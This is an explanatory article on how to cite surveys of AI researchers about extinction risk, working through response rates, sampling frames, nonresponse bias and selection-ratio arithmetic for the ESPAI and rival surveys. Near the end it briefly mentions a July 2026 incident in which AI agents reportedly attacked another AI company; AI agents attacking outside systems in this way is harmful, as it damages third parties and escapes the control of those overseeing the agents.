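# Disclosing response rates and sampling caveats when citing surveys of AI experts

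## What AI expert surveys measure and why their sampling is disputed

Surveys of AI researchers collect their predictions about when machines will be able to do human work and how good or bad the consequences will be. The longest-running series, according to its organisers, is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research project AI Impacts ran it in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738), 2023 (2,778) and 2024 (1,580), according to its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Journalists and campaigners cite the results as evidence that many experts fear a catastrophe. But most of the researchers AI Impacts invites don't respond, and people who use the figures disagree about how much this matters and whether readers need to be told.

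In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a much-read opinion article published in Time in April 2023, Tegmark (2023) asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then wrote that half of AI researchers give AI the same odds. He made this claim twice, each time linking to the 2022 ESPAI. A commenter on an online forum replied that the claim was misleading as phrased because it held for respondents, who were 17% of the people AI Impacts had contacted. Another commenter agreed that response rates were worth mentioning but doubted that a higher one would have changed the result, and suggested a bet on it.

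The correction is accurate. The organisers of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* emailed about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, some of them partial. Among respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, and 25% put the chance at zero. Rounding 48% up to "half" is harmless. Generalising from respondents to "AI researchers" may also be harmless, but it requires an argument, which Tegmark did not give.

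Such figures reached a much larger public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just discovered that AI researchers put odds of 10%, 20% or more on a catastrophe. Loose wording persists in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which reports that "more than half of those questioned" favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. "Those questioned" could mean everyone who received the questions or only the people who answered them.

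### What the questions ask

The 48% comes from a question in which AI Impacts told participants to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean but not the median.

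Tegmark leaves out the condition, so his half can include researchers who doubt that such machines will ever exist. He also presents extinction as the outcome the question asked about, when the question gave it as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

To find out what participants had in mind, AI Impacts asked some of them more directly how probable it was that future AI advances would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was again 5%. A different random group was asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one, so AI Impacts suggests that the discrepancy reflects either chance differences between the two groups or the common tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general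 one. In 2023 AI Impacts added a version limited to the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published paper on the 2023 round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The results of the 2024 round came out only in September 2026. A Czech news article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives that round's median as 10% and its mean as 18%, from 1,489 answers.

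The phrase about disempowerment matters because a respondent who expects people to live on with no say over their future can give the same number as one who expects everybody to die. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that the answers do not show how much probability respondents put on literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction assigned to extinction is low, and she grants that simplifying the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Gizmodo made this simplification in its headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. A 2024 TIME profile of Grace was more careful, reporting that "a majority of respondents" saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes".

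Some critics object to the questions more than to the sample. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey dwells on "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most of the researchers consider existential risk a concern. Neither a perfect response rate nor a caveat about who answered would address van Erven's objection.

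### Who answered, and the terms for it

A survey's *sampling frame* is the list of people from which its organisers choose whom to invite. In 2022 AI Impacts started with researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, in 2021. It randomly divided them between its own survey and another team's, and wrote to those whose email addresses it could find. This frame limits whom the results can describe, since an engineer at an AI company who publishes nothing could not have been invited. Some collections of expert opinion have no frame. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, whom it had approached through its own contacts. SMARTmania reports that Palisade admits the interviewees are not representative and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

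The *response rate* is the share of eligible invited people who answered. For the 2022 ESPAI it was 738 out of about 4,271, or 17%. The rate depends on who counts as invited and who counts as having answered, and sometimes nobody can calculate it for the whole sample. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported in 2026 that more than 270 international experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm, defined as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years without further safeguards. In the underlying study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the researchers could track responses for two of their recruitment channels. They invited 826 experts through those channels, and 163 (20%) completed the survey.

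A low response rate biases a survey's results if the people who answer differ, on the matter asked about, from those who don't. This is called *nonresponse bias*. Without it, a 17% response rate still gives the right picture, apart from chance. In the 2023 ESPAI, women took part at about 66% of the base rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so the results lean slightly towards the extremes. AI Impacts argues that the effect is small because only about one in ten of the researchers were women.

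Critics worry more about *self-selection*, where people's views or interests affect whether they answer. An audience at a public event is an obvious example. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered an adapted ESPAI question before the talk. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, and its median fell in the 40–60% band. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the original question gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

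*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection as one explanation for the gap, along with differences in population, question wording and answer format, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

Self-selection could bias the ESPAI's results in either direction. Grace thinks researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and a handful of people wrote to check that safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But two of the twelve people who explained in 2024 why they had declined said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect of this on an extinction figure is unclear,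 because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also think it more dangerous.

*Item nonresponse* means skipping a question in a survey one has started. It was rare in 2023, when on average 96% of the people who saw one of the ordinary questions answered it. Readers often suspect otherwise because AI Impacts shows many questions only to a random subset of respondents. In the forum discussion of Tegmark's article, for example, a commenter counted just 149 answers, 20% of respondents, to one version of the extinction question and took this as a further weakness of the claim. But AI Impacts had shown that version to only some participants, and the 48% came from the separate question with five outcomes.

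The last term, *margin of error*, is the most likely to give false confidence. It accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for nonresponse bias. For a share p among n respondents, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.48 and n = 738, the margin is about 3.6 percentage points, assuming that all 738 answered the question and were a random sample. The formula does not include the number of people invited. With the 2,778 respondents of 2023, the margin for a similar share is about 1.9 points, although the response rate that year was slightly lower, at 15%. A survey can therefore have a smaller margin of error than an earlier one while its exposure to nonresponse bias is the same or worse.

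### Direct and indirect uncertainty

The difference between a margin of error and a response rate is an example of a broader distinction. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019, Royal Society Open Science) distinguishes direct from indirect uncertainty. *Direct uncertainty* is about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and people usually express it as a range or a probability. *Indirect uncertainty* is about the quality of the evidence behind the claim, and people usually express it as a list of caveats or a rating such as "low quality".

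Their clearest example is a criminal trial. Direct uncertainty covers the probability that the suspect is guilty and the strength of a DNA match, which an expert might express as a ratio of 10 million to one. How far the court should trust that ratio is a separate question, and depends on the size and quality of the DNA database and on whether someone contaminated the sample.

A low response rate creates the same kind of uncertainty as the DNA database. A margin of error, as in "48%, plus or minus 3.6 points", measures how far off the number might be through chance. If only 17% of those invited answered, readers have reason to trust the number less, but they can't tell from the response rate how large the error is or in which direction it runs. Van der Bles and colleagues note that uncertainty from unrepresentative samples can be harder to quantify than sampling variation and yet possibly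 larger. A writer who reports only the margin of error may therefore be leaving out the larger source of uncertainty.

A caveat can become direct uncertainty if someone estimates the bias and widens the interval to match. In medicine, researchers have asked experts to express their doubts about weaker studies as probability distributions for the likely bias, and have added these to the published intervals. The method requires readers to accept quantified expert judgement, which is a demanding requirement when the experts' own judgement is in dispute.

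ESPAI figures are easy to misread because they combine two kinds of percentage. Each respondent's 10% expresses uncertainty about the future of humanity, while the 48% is the share of respondents who held such a view in 2022. A sampling caveat applies to generalizing from those respondents to researchers as a whole. If all 4,271 people had answered, AI Impacts would have known the share in that group almost exactly, but the researchers could still have been wrong about the risk. Grace recommends treating the researchers' forecasts as rough estimates.

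### What a caveat is supposed to achieve

Someone who cites the 2022 figure can omit the response rate, as Tegmark does, which keeps the sentence short but means that readers have to check the link to find it. A writer can instead include it, for example by saying that 48% of the 738 researchers who answered, out of about 4,271 contacted, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is accurate, but few readers know whether a 17% response rate is poor for a survey of this type. Van der Bles and colleagues raise the same problem with quality ratings, because the threshold between high and low quality can vary by field and non-experts might not know where it is.

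The remaining option is to state the caveat and add what is known about its effect on the figure. AI Impacts introduced the 2022 questionnaire as a study of progress in artificial intelligence, without mentioning extinction, which gave researchers worried about that risk less reason to volunteer. But the views of the 83% who did not answer remain unknown. This option is the most informative, but it is also the longest and relies on evidence that comes largely from the survey's own organisers.

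Choosing among these depends on whether a caveat succeeds by keeping readers persuaded that many AI researchers are alarmed or by leaving them as confident as the evidence warrants. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate the conflict between these aims with the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. According to the official inquiry, the government wanted a document it could use to advocate its policy, while the intelligence committee wanted to give a dispassionate assessment. The published text did not make the committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough. The dossier may have persuaded more people as a result, but it left them surer than the intelligence justified.

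A caveat may make a statistic less persuasive but bring readers' confidence closer to what the evidence supports. Suppose a reader of Tegmark's article is certain that half of all AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, then learns that only 17% of those surveyed responded and decides that the true share could well be a third. This weakens an advocate's case, but the reader's belief has arguably improved, because a survey with 83% nonresponse can't support that certainty. AI Impacts took this view when it wrote that stating uncertainty makes people less confident in a number, "as it should", in its *Paper Summary* of experiments that appeared in 2020 as van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues' *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

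A caveat can lower belief too much. A reader who hears that the response rate was 17% and concludes that the survey is worthless has discarded real information, so the caveat has failed by both standards. A caveat can also raise belief, because a writer's candour may make the whole message more credible and leave readers more confident in the figure after hearing a reason to doubt it. An advocate would welcome that, but it is suspect by the second standard unless the candour is itself good evidence that the writer has checked the figure carefully. Telling a healthy drop in belief from an excessive one requires an estimate of how far nonresponse could have moved the 48%, and experiments on readers can't provide that estimate.

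## Finding out who was asked and who answered

Any estimate of how far nonresponse moved a survey figure starts from two counts: the people the organisers invited and the people who answered. News reports often give only one of these, and the organisers' own pages may offer several versions of each. It helps to look for them in this order:

1. Identify the sampling frame, including which venues or organisations it draws on and for which year.
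2. Count the invitations.
3. Find out how many addresses failed and how many of the people invited did not belong in the frame.
4. Count the responses, and check what the organisers accept as a response.
5. Find the number of people who answered the particular question behind the quoted figure.

The first four steps give the response rate, which is relevant to nonresponse bias. The fifth gives the number to use in a margin-of-error calculation. Much of the confusion about the ESPAI comes from dividing a count from step five by a count from step two.

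### Standard definitions of a response rate

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, publishes six definitions of the response rate, numbered RR1 to RR6. All six sort the people on the list into the same groups. *I* is the number who completed the survey and *P* the number who completed part of it. *N* is the number of eligible people who did not take part, including those who refused, those who broke off early and those the organisers never reached. *U* is the number of people whose eligibility is unknown. All six definitions exclude people known to be ineligible.

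The two strictest definitions are:

RR1 = I / (I + P + N + U)

RR2 = (I + P) / (I + P + N + U)

RR3 and RR4 are the same as RR1 and RR2, except that they multiply *U* by *e*, an estimate of the share of the unknown group that is eligible. RR5 and RR6 leave *U* out, which is legitimate only if there are no unknown cases or the organisers can safely assume that none is eligible. The odd-numbered definitions count only completed surveys as responses, and the even-numbered ones add partial surveys.

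A researcher whose email address has stopped working is still eligible because she published the paper that put her on the list, so under these definitions she stays in the denominator.

### Working out the 2023 rate

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives enough detail to follow all five steps. The frame was everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, or 92%, which implies a list of about 21,800 names. It put the addresses in random order and used the first 2,006 for a pilot study, offering payment to half of that group and nothing to the other half. After comparing the two response rates, it decided to pay everyone $50, and it wrote to the rest on 15 October. When the survey closed on 24 October, 1,607 of the 20,066 addresses had failed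 and 2,778 people had answered at least one question.

AI Impacts divides 2,778 by the 18,459 working addresses and reports a response rate of 15%. Dividing by all 20,066 addresses gives 13.8%. One could also include the authors whose addresses AI Impacts never found, or count only the 95% of respondents who got as far as the last question:

| | Working addresses (18,459) | All addresses found (20,066) | All authors in the frame (about 21,800) |
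|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at least one question (2,778) | 15.0% | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| Reached the last question (about 2,640) | 14.3% | 13.2% | 12.1% |

The middle column is closest to AAPOR's definitions, but its 13.8% is slightly higher than RR2 would be, because AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question, while AAPOR treats people who break off early as nonrespondents. The 15% is still reasonable to report. It is the share who answered among people who could have received the invitation, though an address that doesn't bounce may belong to someone who never reads it.

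The choice of denominator hardly matters to a reader who only wants a rough idea, since 15% and 13.8% are both about one in seven. It matters more when comparing surveys that used different denominators.

The response rate also depends on how many reminders the organisers send, so surveys of equally willing researchers can report very different rates. In the 2022 round, AI Impacts tried out several versions of its invitation and got responses from 8% to 9% of recipients. After several reminders, the figure was about 17%.

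AI Impacts says 15% is not low, and cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys. Hamilton found that rates fall as invitation lists grow, and that specialised populations such as scientists tend to respond less. His results imply a rate of around 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, so the 2023 round did fairly well by comparison. This shows that AI Impacts ran the survey competently, but a typical response rate does not protect against nonresponse bias. If most large surveys of scientists get replies from one person in ten, most of them are exposed to it.

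### The 2024 round

The Hungarian business news site Portfolio gives the counts for the 2024 ESPAI. In December 2024, AI Impacts ran the survey, sending invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 responses, then removed respondents it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis. AI Impacts' website confirms the 1,580, but the other counts are second-hand, so anyone citing them formally should check them against the survey paper.

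The response rate is 10.3% (2,052 out of 19,874). The title of AI Impacts' report gives the more prominent number, 1,580, but it is a mistake to divide that by 19,874 to get 8%. Doing so removes 472 wrongly invited people from the numerator but leaves all the wrongly invited people who ignored the email in the denominator.

The number of mistaken invitations among the 17,822 nonrespondents is unknown, but AAPOR's *e* exists for this kind of problem. If mistakes were as common among nonrespondents as among respondents (23%), about 15,300 invitations went to eligible researchers, and 1,580 out of 15,300 is again 10.3%. If wrongly invited people were half as likely to answer as eligible researchers, which seems plausible for a survey about somebody else's field, the response rate among eligible researchers was 12.7%. If they were twice as likely to answer, it was 9.1%. The rate falls to about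 8% only if nearly every wrongly invited person replied.

Participation probably fell between the two rounds. Portfolio doesn't report how many addresses failed in 2024, so the 10.3% response rate appears to be a share of all the addresses, and the comparable figure for 2023 is 13.8% rather than 15%. AI Impacts' account of the 2023 method doesn't mention removing anyone invited by mistake. Either mistaken invitations were a new problem in 2024 or the 2,778 respondents in 2023 include some people who didn't belong in the sampling frame.

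On the general question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next even if few respondents change their views. Reporting only that the median doubled is accurate but makes the change sound larger than it is when measured by the mean. Some of the change may also come from a different mix of respondents, since the response rate and the screening both changed between rounds.

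The 1,489 answers cover all three versions of the question combined, so that count should not be cited with the results for the general version alone. The combined mean was 18.2%. Of those who answered, 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least a 25% chance.

The other main results are less one-sided than the extinction figures. The researchers' combined forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. AI Impacts also asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic, and 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. In 2023, 38% chose faster and 35% slower. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. 72% wanted society to give AI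 safety research more priority, compared with 70% a year earlier.

AI Impacts' 2024 survey was smaller than its 2023 survey, although its website describes the 2024 round as "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time". The same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The 2024 round had 19,874 invitations, 2,052 responses and 1,580 people analysed, and the 2023 round was larger on each count. The label would have fitted the 2023 survey, which AI Impacts called "probably the biggest ever" when it published the results. Anyone citing the 2024 figures should leave the label out. Size is also weak evidence of quality, because a survey team can collect more responses by sending more invitations, even if a smaller share of people answer.

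### Did only 3% answer the extinction question?

One claim about the 2022 round is that only 3% of the researchers contacted answered its question about extinction. The arithmetic is roughly right, since one version of the question received 149 answers, or 3.5% of the about 4,271 people contacted. If this were a response rate, it would be a very poor one.

Of the 4,271 researchers contacted, 738 chose to respond. Random assignment of question versions accounts for nearly all of the further drop to 149. Researchers' opinions could have affected whether they responded, but not which version they saw. The 149 are therefore close to a random sample of the 738, and their answers are about as exposed to nonresponse bias as the rest of the survey. The response rate to quote with those answers is 17%.

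The small count makes the result for this one version less precise. For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 149 answers, compared with 3.6 points if all 738 had answered.

The random-assignment explanation fails if many people saw the question and skipped it. Readers can check this by dividing the number who answered by the number who saw it, and the best published evidence is for 2023. That year, AI Impacts assigned about half of the respondents to the general version of the extinction question and about a quarter to each of the other two. Each version received between 655 and 1,321 answers, and 95% of all respondents answered one of them. A separate question, on how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be, received 2,704 answers, or 97%. AI Impacts describes its other rounds as very similar. If people in 2022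 skipped questions as rarely as in 2023, about 155 saw the version that 149 answered.

Some critics suspect that unconcerned researchers gave up in annoyance when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts worked out the worst case for its 2023 survey. It assumed that the 5% of participants who never reached the end were the 5% least worried about AI, and that the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the final extinction question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%, the same as the headline median. The calculation covers only people who started the survey, not the much larger group who never opened it.

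The same mistake is easy to make with 2023 data. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers, which is the right number for the question it uses. A reader who divides 1,321 by 20,066 will get 6.6% and may conclude that AI Impacts exaggerated its response rate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* avoids the problem by reporting both that 2,778 people were surveyed and that 1,321 answered the question.

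### A reassuring figure with a lower response rate

People who think the alarm is exaggerated have a survey of their own to cite. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to the technology, partly to compare these with the public's. In answer to an open question, according to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. (This 3% has nothing to do with the 3% in the dispute over the 2022 ESPAI.)

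AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%. With more than 4,000 respondents, that implies at least 100,000 invitations. AI Impacts also says that the UCL team did not choose its survey population transparently, does not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. The exclusion raises the same problem as the 1,580 in the 2024 ESPAI. If the 4% counts only the surveys that the team kept, the rate before exclusions was about 5%. If it counts all completed surveys, the results include answers from only about 3% of the people invited.

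AI Impacts was defending its own survey against a larger one, so readers should treat its description as a competitor's account. Still, nothing in that account suggests the UCL figure needs a lighter caveat than the ESPAI's. About 96% of the researchers invited did not answer, compared with 85% in the 2023 ESPAI, and their main concerns are just as unknown. Someone who dismisses the ESPAI because most researchers didn't answer it can't then use the UCL result to show that researchers are calm.

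The two surveys would not contradict each other even if everyone had responded, because they asked different questions. The UCL researchers asked an open question, and the 3% is the share of respondents who put existential risk first. AI Impacts named an outcome and asked how probable it was. A researcher may think there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and still worry more about something she already sees happening.

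The 2024 ESPAI shows this pattern within a single sample. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, 77% about the manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. If AI Impacts had asked them to name one primary concern, most would probably have chosen something other than extinction, although the median probability they gave it was 10%. Portfolio draws the same conclusion and says that the UCL result does not refute the ESPAI's.

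### The surveys side by side

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and also got a less alarming result. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the median answer to a similar question was a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in the ESPAI in both 2016 and 2022.

The table gives the main counts for all six surveys. A dash means that there is no confirmed figure.

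| Survey | Frame | Fieldwork | Invitations | Responses | Response rate | Answers to the quoted question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two venues | 2016 | – | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors at leading AI conferences | 2019 | – | 524 | – | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | Half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML, chosen at random | 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 149 (one version of the extinction question) |
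| ESPAI 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 11–24 October 2023 | 20,066, of which 18,459 worked | 2,778 | 13.8% of all addresses, 15% of working ones | 1,321 (general version) |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2023 authors at six venues | December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10.3% | 1,489 (three versions combined) |
| UCL survey | AI researchers selected by the UCL team | – | At least 100,000, implied by the rate | More than 4,000 | 4%, according to AI Impacts | – (open question) |

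The rates in the table are not strictly comparable because the organisers treat failed addresses and partial answers differently. This may explain the differences between 13.8%, 15% and 17%, but those between 17%, 10% and 4% are too large for it to explain.

Apart from the 2024 ESPAI, the surveys with the most respondents have the lowest response rates. The UCL team heard from more than five times as many people as AI Impacts did in 2022, but from a much smaller share of those it contacted. A citation that gives only the number of respondents makes the UCL survey look like the strongest of the six.

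Some surveys can't go into such a table. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online about the dangers of AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, says that the participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, and that almost four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The article does not say how many researchers Cybernews invited or how it found them. Without those facts, a careful writer would have to say that the response rate is unknown.

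Readers can sometimes work out how many people answered a question even when the article leaves the number out. Playtech reports that 30.4% of the Cybernews respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system could become a major risk to humanity within five years. No whole number of people out of 103 gives 30.4%, but 31 out of 102 does, and the other percentages reported for that question also fit 102, so one person probably skipped it. With about 100 answers, the margin of error for a percentage near 50% is almost 10 points even if the sample was random, so the decimal places imply far more precision than the survey has.

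### People the frame leaves out

The counts so far cover only people the organisers tried to reach, but a frame can also miss people who matter to the claim. The most important gap in the ESPAI is staff at frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable AI systems. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey's authors think their sample probably under-represents these researchers, because frontier companies have been publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds participants. It adds that the sample does not reflect the views of all AI experts and is not representative of the AI industry.

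A higher response rate would not fix this gap. The gap matters most when a writer describes "researchers who publish at leading AI venues" as "the people building AI", as campaigners may want to do.

The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess, because frontier staff may know more about what the newest systems can do but may also have financial reasons to think the technology will turn out well. We can't determine the direction from the Palisade Research interviews. SMARTmania reports that those who agreed to take part were mainly people with something to say, and that Palisade had released only 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed.

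The sampling frame has also changed over time. Through 2022, AI Impacts invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added four venues, including AAAI and IJCAI, which it describes as often considered "tier 1.5" and as covering a wider range of AI topics. Differences between the 2022 and 2023 results could therefore reflect a different mix of researchers as well as changes in researchers' opinions. The wider frame seems not to have mattered much for the extinction questions, because their medians stayed the same. The 2023 and 2024 surveys used the same venues, so their results are easier to compare in this respect.

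Finally, the sampling frame ties the results to a particular time. The 2024 list contains people who had published in 2023, and they answered in December 2024, 21 months before the results appeared. The list omits researchers who entered the field later, and the respondents gave their opinions before the events that made the results newsworthy, including Coxon's resignation and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A writer who used the phrase "AI researchers now think" in an article from the autumn of 2026 would be wrong about the date even if the respondents were perfectly representative.

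## Estimating how far self-selection could move the figure

In the 2024 ESPAI, 51% of the researchers who answered the extinction questions put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). With 1,489 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. About nine in ten of the invited researchers didn't answer, and the error this causes depends on how much their views differ from those of the researchers who did.

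### Where the bias comes from

Let r be the response rate, R the respondents' average answer, and N the average answer that nonrespondents would have given. The average for everyone invited is a weighted mix of the two:

everyone's average = r × R + (1 − r) × N

The bias is the respondents' average minus everyone's average:

bias = R − r × R − (1 − r) × N = (1 − r) × (R − N)

The formula applies to the 51% because a percentage of people is also an average (each researcher counts as 1 if they gave at least a 10% chance and 0 if they didn't). If 41% of the nonrespondents would have given at least a 10% chance, the bias is 0.9 × 10, or 9 points, and the true share among everyone invited is 42%. If 51% of them would have, there is no bias, however few people answered. If 61% would have, the published figure is 9 points too low.

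The response rate affects only the first factor, which barely changes when few people answer. It is 0.85 at a 15% response rate, 0.90 at 10% and 0.96 at 4%. The second factor, the gap in opinion between the two groups, matters much more. A survey with a 60% response rate and a 25-point gap has a bias of 10 points, while one with a 10% response rate and a 5-point gap has a bias of 4.5 points. So a reader can't tell from the response rate alone which of two surveys is more biased.

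Raising the response rate does not always reduce the bias. If reminders double the number of responses from both concerned and unconcerned researchers, the concerned share of respondents stays at 51% and the error does not change. Reminders and payments reduce the bias only if they bring in proportionally more of the underrepresented group.

### The range without any assumptions

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the nonrespondents. With a 10% response rate, the 51% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance make up about 5% of everyone invited (0.10 × 51%). The true share could be anywhere from about 5%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower number, to about 95% (5% + 90%), if they all would have given at least 10%.

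The width of this range is 1 minus the response rate, so it is 85 percentage points for a survey that 15% of people answer and would still be 40 points if 60% answered. The range is useful for judging strong claims. The 2024 survey doesn't prove that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk, because the data alone are compatible with only 5% of researchers seeing one. The data also don't show that the nonrespondents are unconcerned.

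Neither end of the range is believable, though. The lower end assumes that none of the nearly 18,000 nonrespondents would have given a 10% chance, although half of the roughly 2,000 respondents did. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how strongly opinion affects the decision to answer.

### The selection ratio

The *selection ratio*, k, is the probability that a concerned researcher answers the survey divided by the probability that an unconcerned one does. "Concerned" here means only that the researcher would give at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome.

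Let t be the true share of concerned researchers and a the response rate among the unconcerned. The response rate among the concerned is then k × a. Out of everyone invited, a share t × k × a are concerned and answer, and a share (1 − t) × a are unconcerned and answer. The concerned share among respondents, s, is therefore

s = t × k / (t × k + 1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

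The table applies this to the 51%. It also gives the response rates that each ratio implies, assuming an overall rate of 10%.

| Selection ratio (k) | True share giving at least a 10% chance | Response rate among the concerned | Response rate among the unconcerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 61% | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | 51% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | 34% | 15% | 7% |
| 3 | 26% | 20% | 7% |
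| 5 | 17% | 30% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 10% | 51% | 5% |

In the last row, only one AI researcher in ten gives such an outcome a 10% chance. To fit the survey result, about half of the concerned researchers would have had to answer, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Self-selection would have to be about that strong for concern to be rare, which is hard to believe of an emailed questionnaire with a vague description. But if concerned researchers were only 1.1 times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be just under 49%. That shift is as large as the whole margin of error, so even slight self-selection makes the "plus or minus 2.5 points" misleading.

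A ratio below 1 means that unconcerned researchers are more likely to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveys attract people who are optimistic about the field. If so, and if those people also worry less about extinction, the ratio could be below 1.

The response rate does not appear in the formula for t, but it limits how large k can be, because no group can answer at a rate above 100%. If 60% of those invited had answered and 51% of respondents were concerned, k could be at most about 2.4, and the true share would be at least about 31%. At a 10% response rate there is almost no such limit, so arguing against a large k requires evidence about how people decided whether to answer.

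### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used a similar argument in January 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI Impacts had posted the results of its 2023 survey. He was replying to a commenter called lilly, who had conducted surveys and was sceptical of this one.

lilly's main objection was that many AI researchers "don't seem too concerned" about risks from AI, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. lilly was not persuaded that low response rates are normal for expert surveys. The median of 26% that AI Impacts cites is a good deal higher than 15%, few large surveys pay participants so well, and perhaps many expert surveys just aren't very useful. lilly also doubted that such a broad group of authors were all experts in any relevant sense.

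Christiano asked how large the bias was supposed to be. In the 2023 survey, roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar outcome. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, he said, the true figure would be about 20% (the formula gives 18%). He granted that this would be a significant revision but thought it comparable to other sources of error in the survey. He also thought a ratio of three was implausibly large and said even two would surprise him. The largest demographic differences in participation were about 1.5 to one, so he started from that ratio and concluded that 40% might really be 30% or 50%. The formula gives 31% for k = 1.5 and exactly 50% if unconcerned researchers were instead 1.5 times as likely to answer.

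One of his reasons was what he called a "piranha problem", the difficulty of having many large, independent influences on the same outcome. If a view about extinction, which the invitation did not mention, could double someone's chance of answering, then dozens of other views and traits just as loosely connected to AI progress should have effects as large. They can't all have such effects, because there is only so much variation in who answers.

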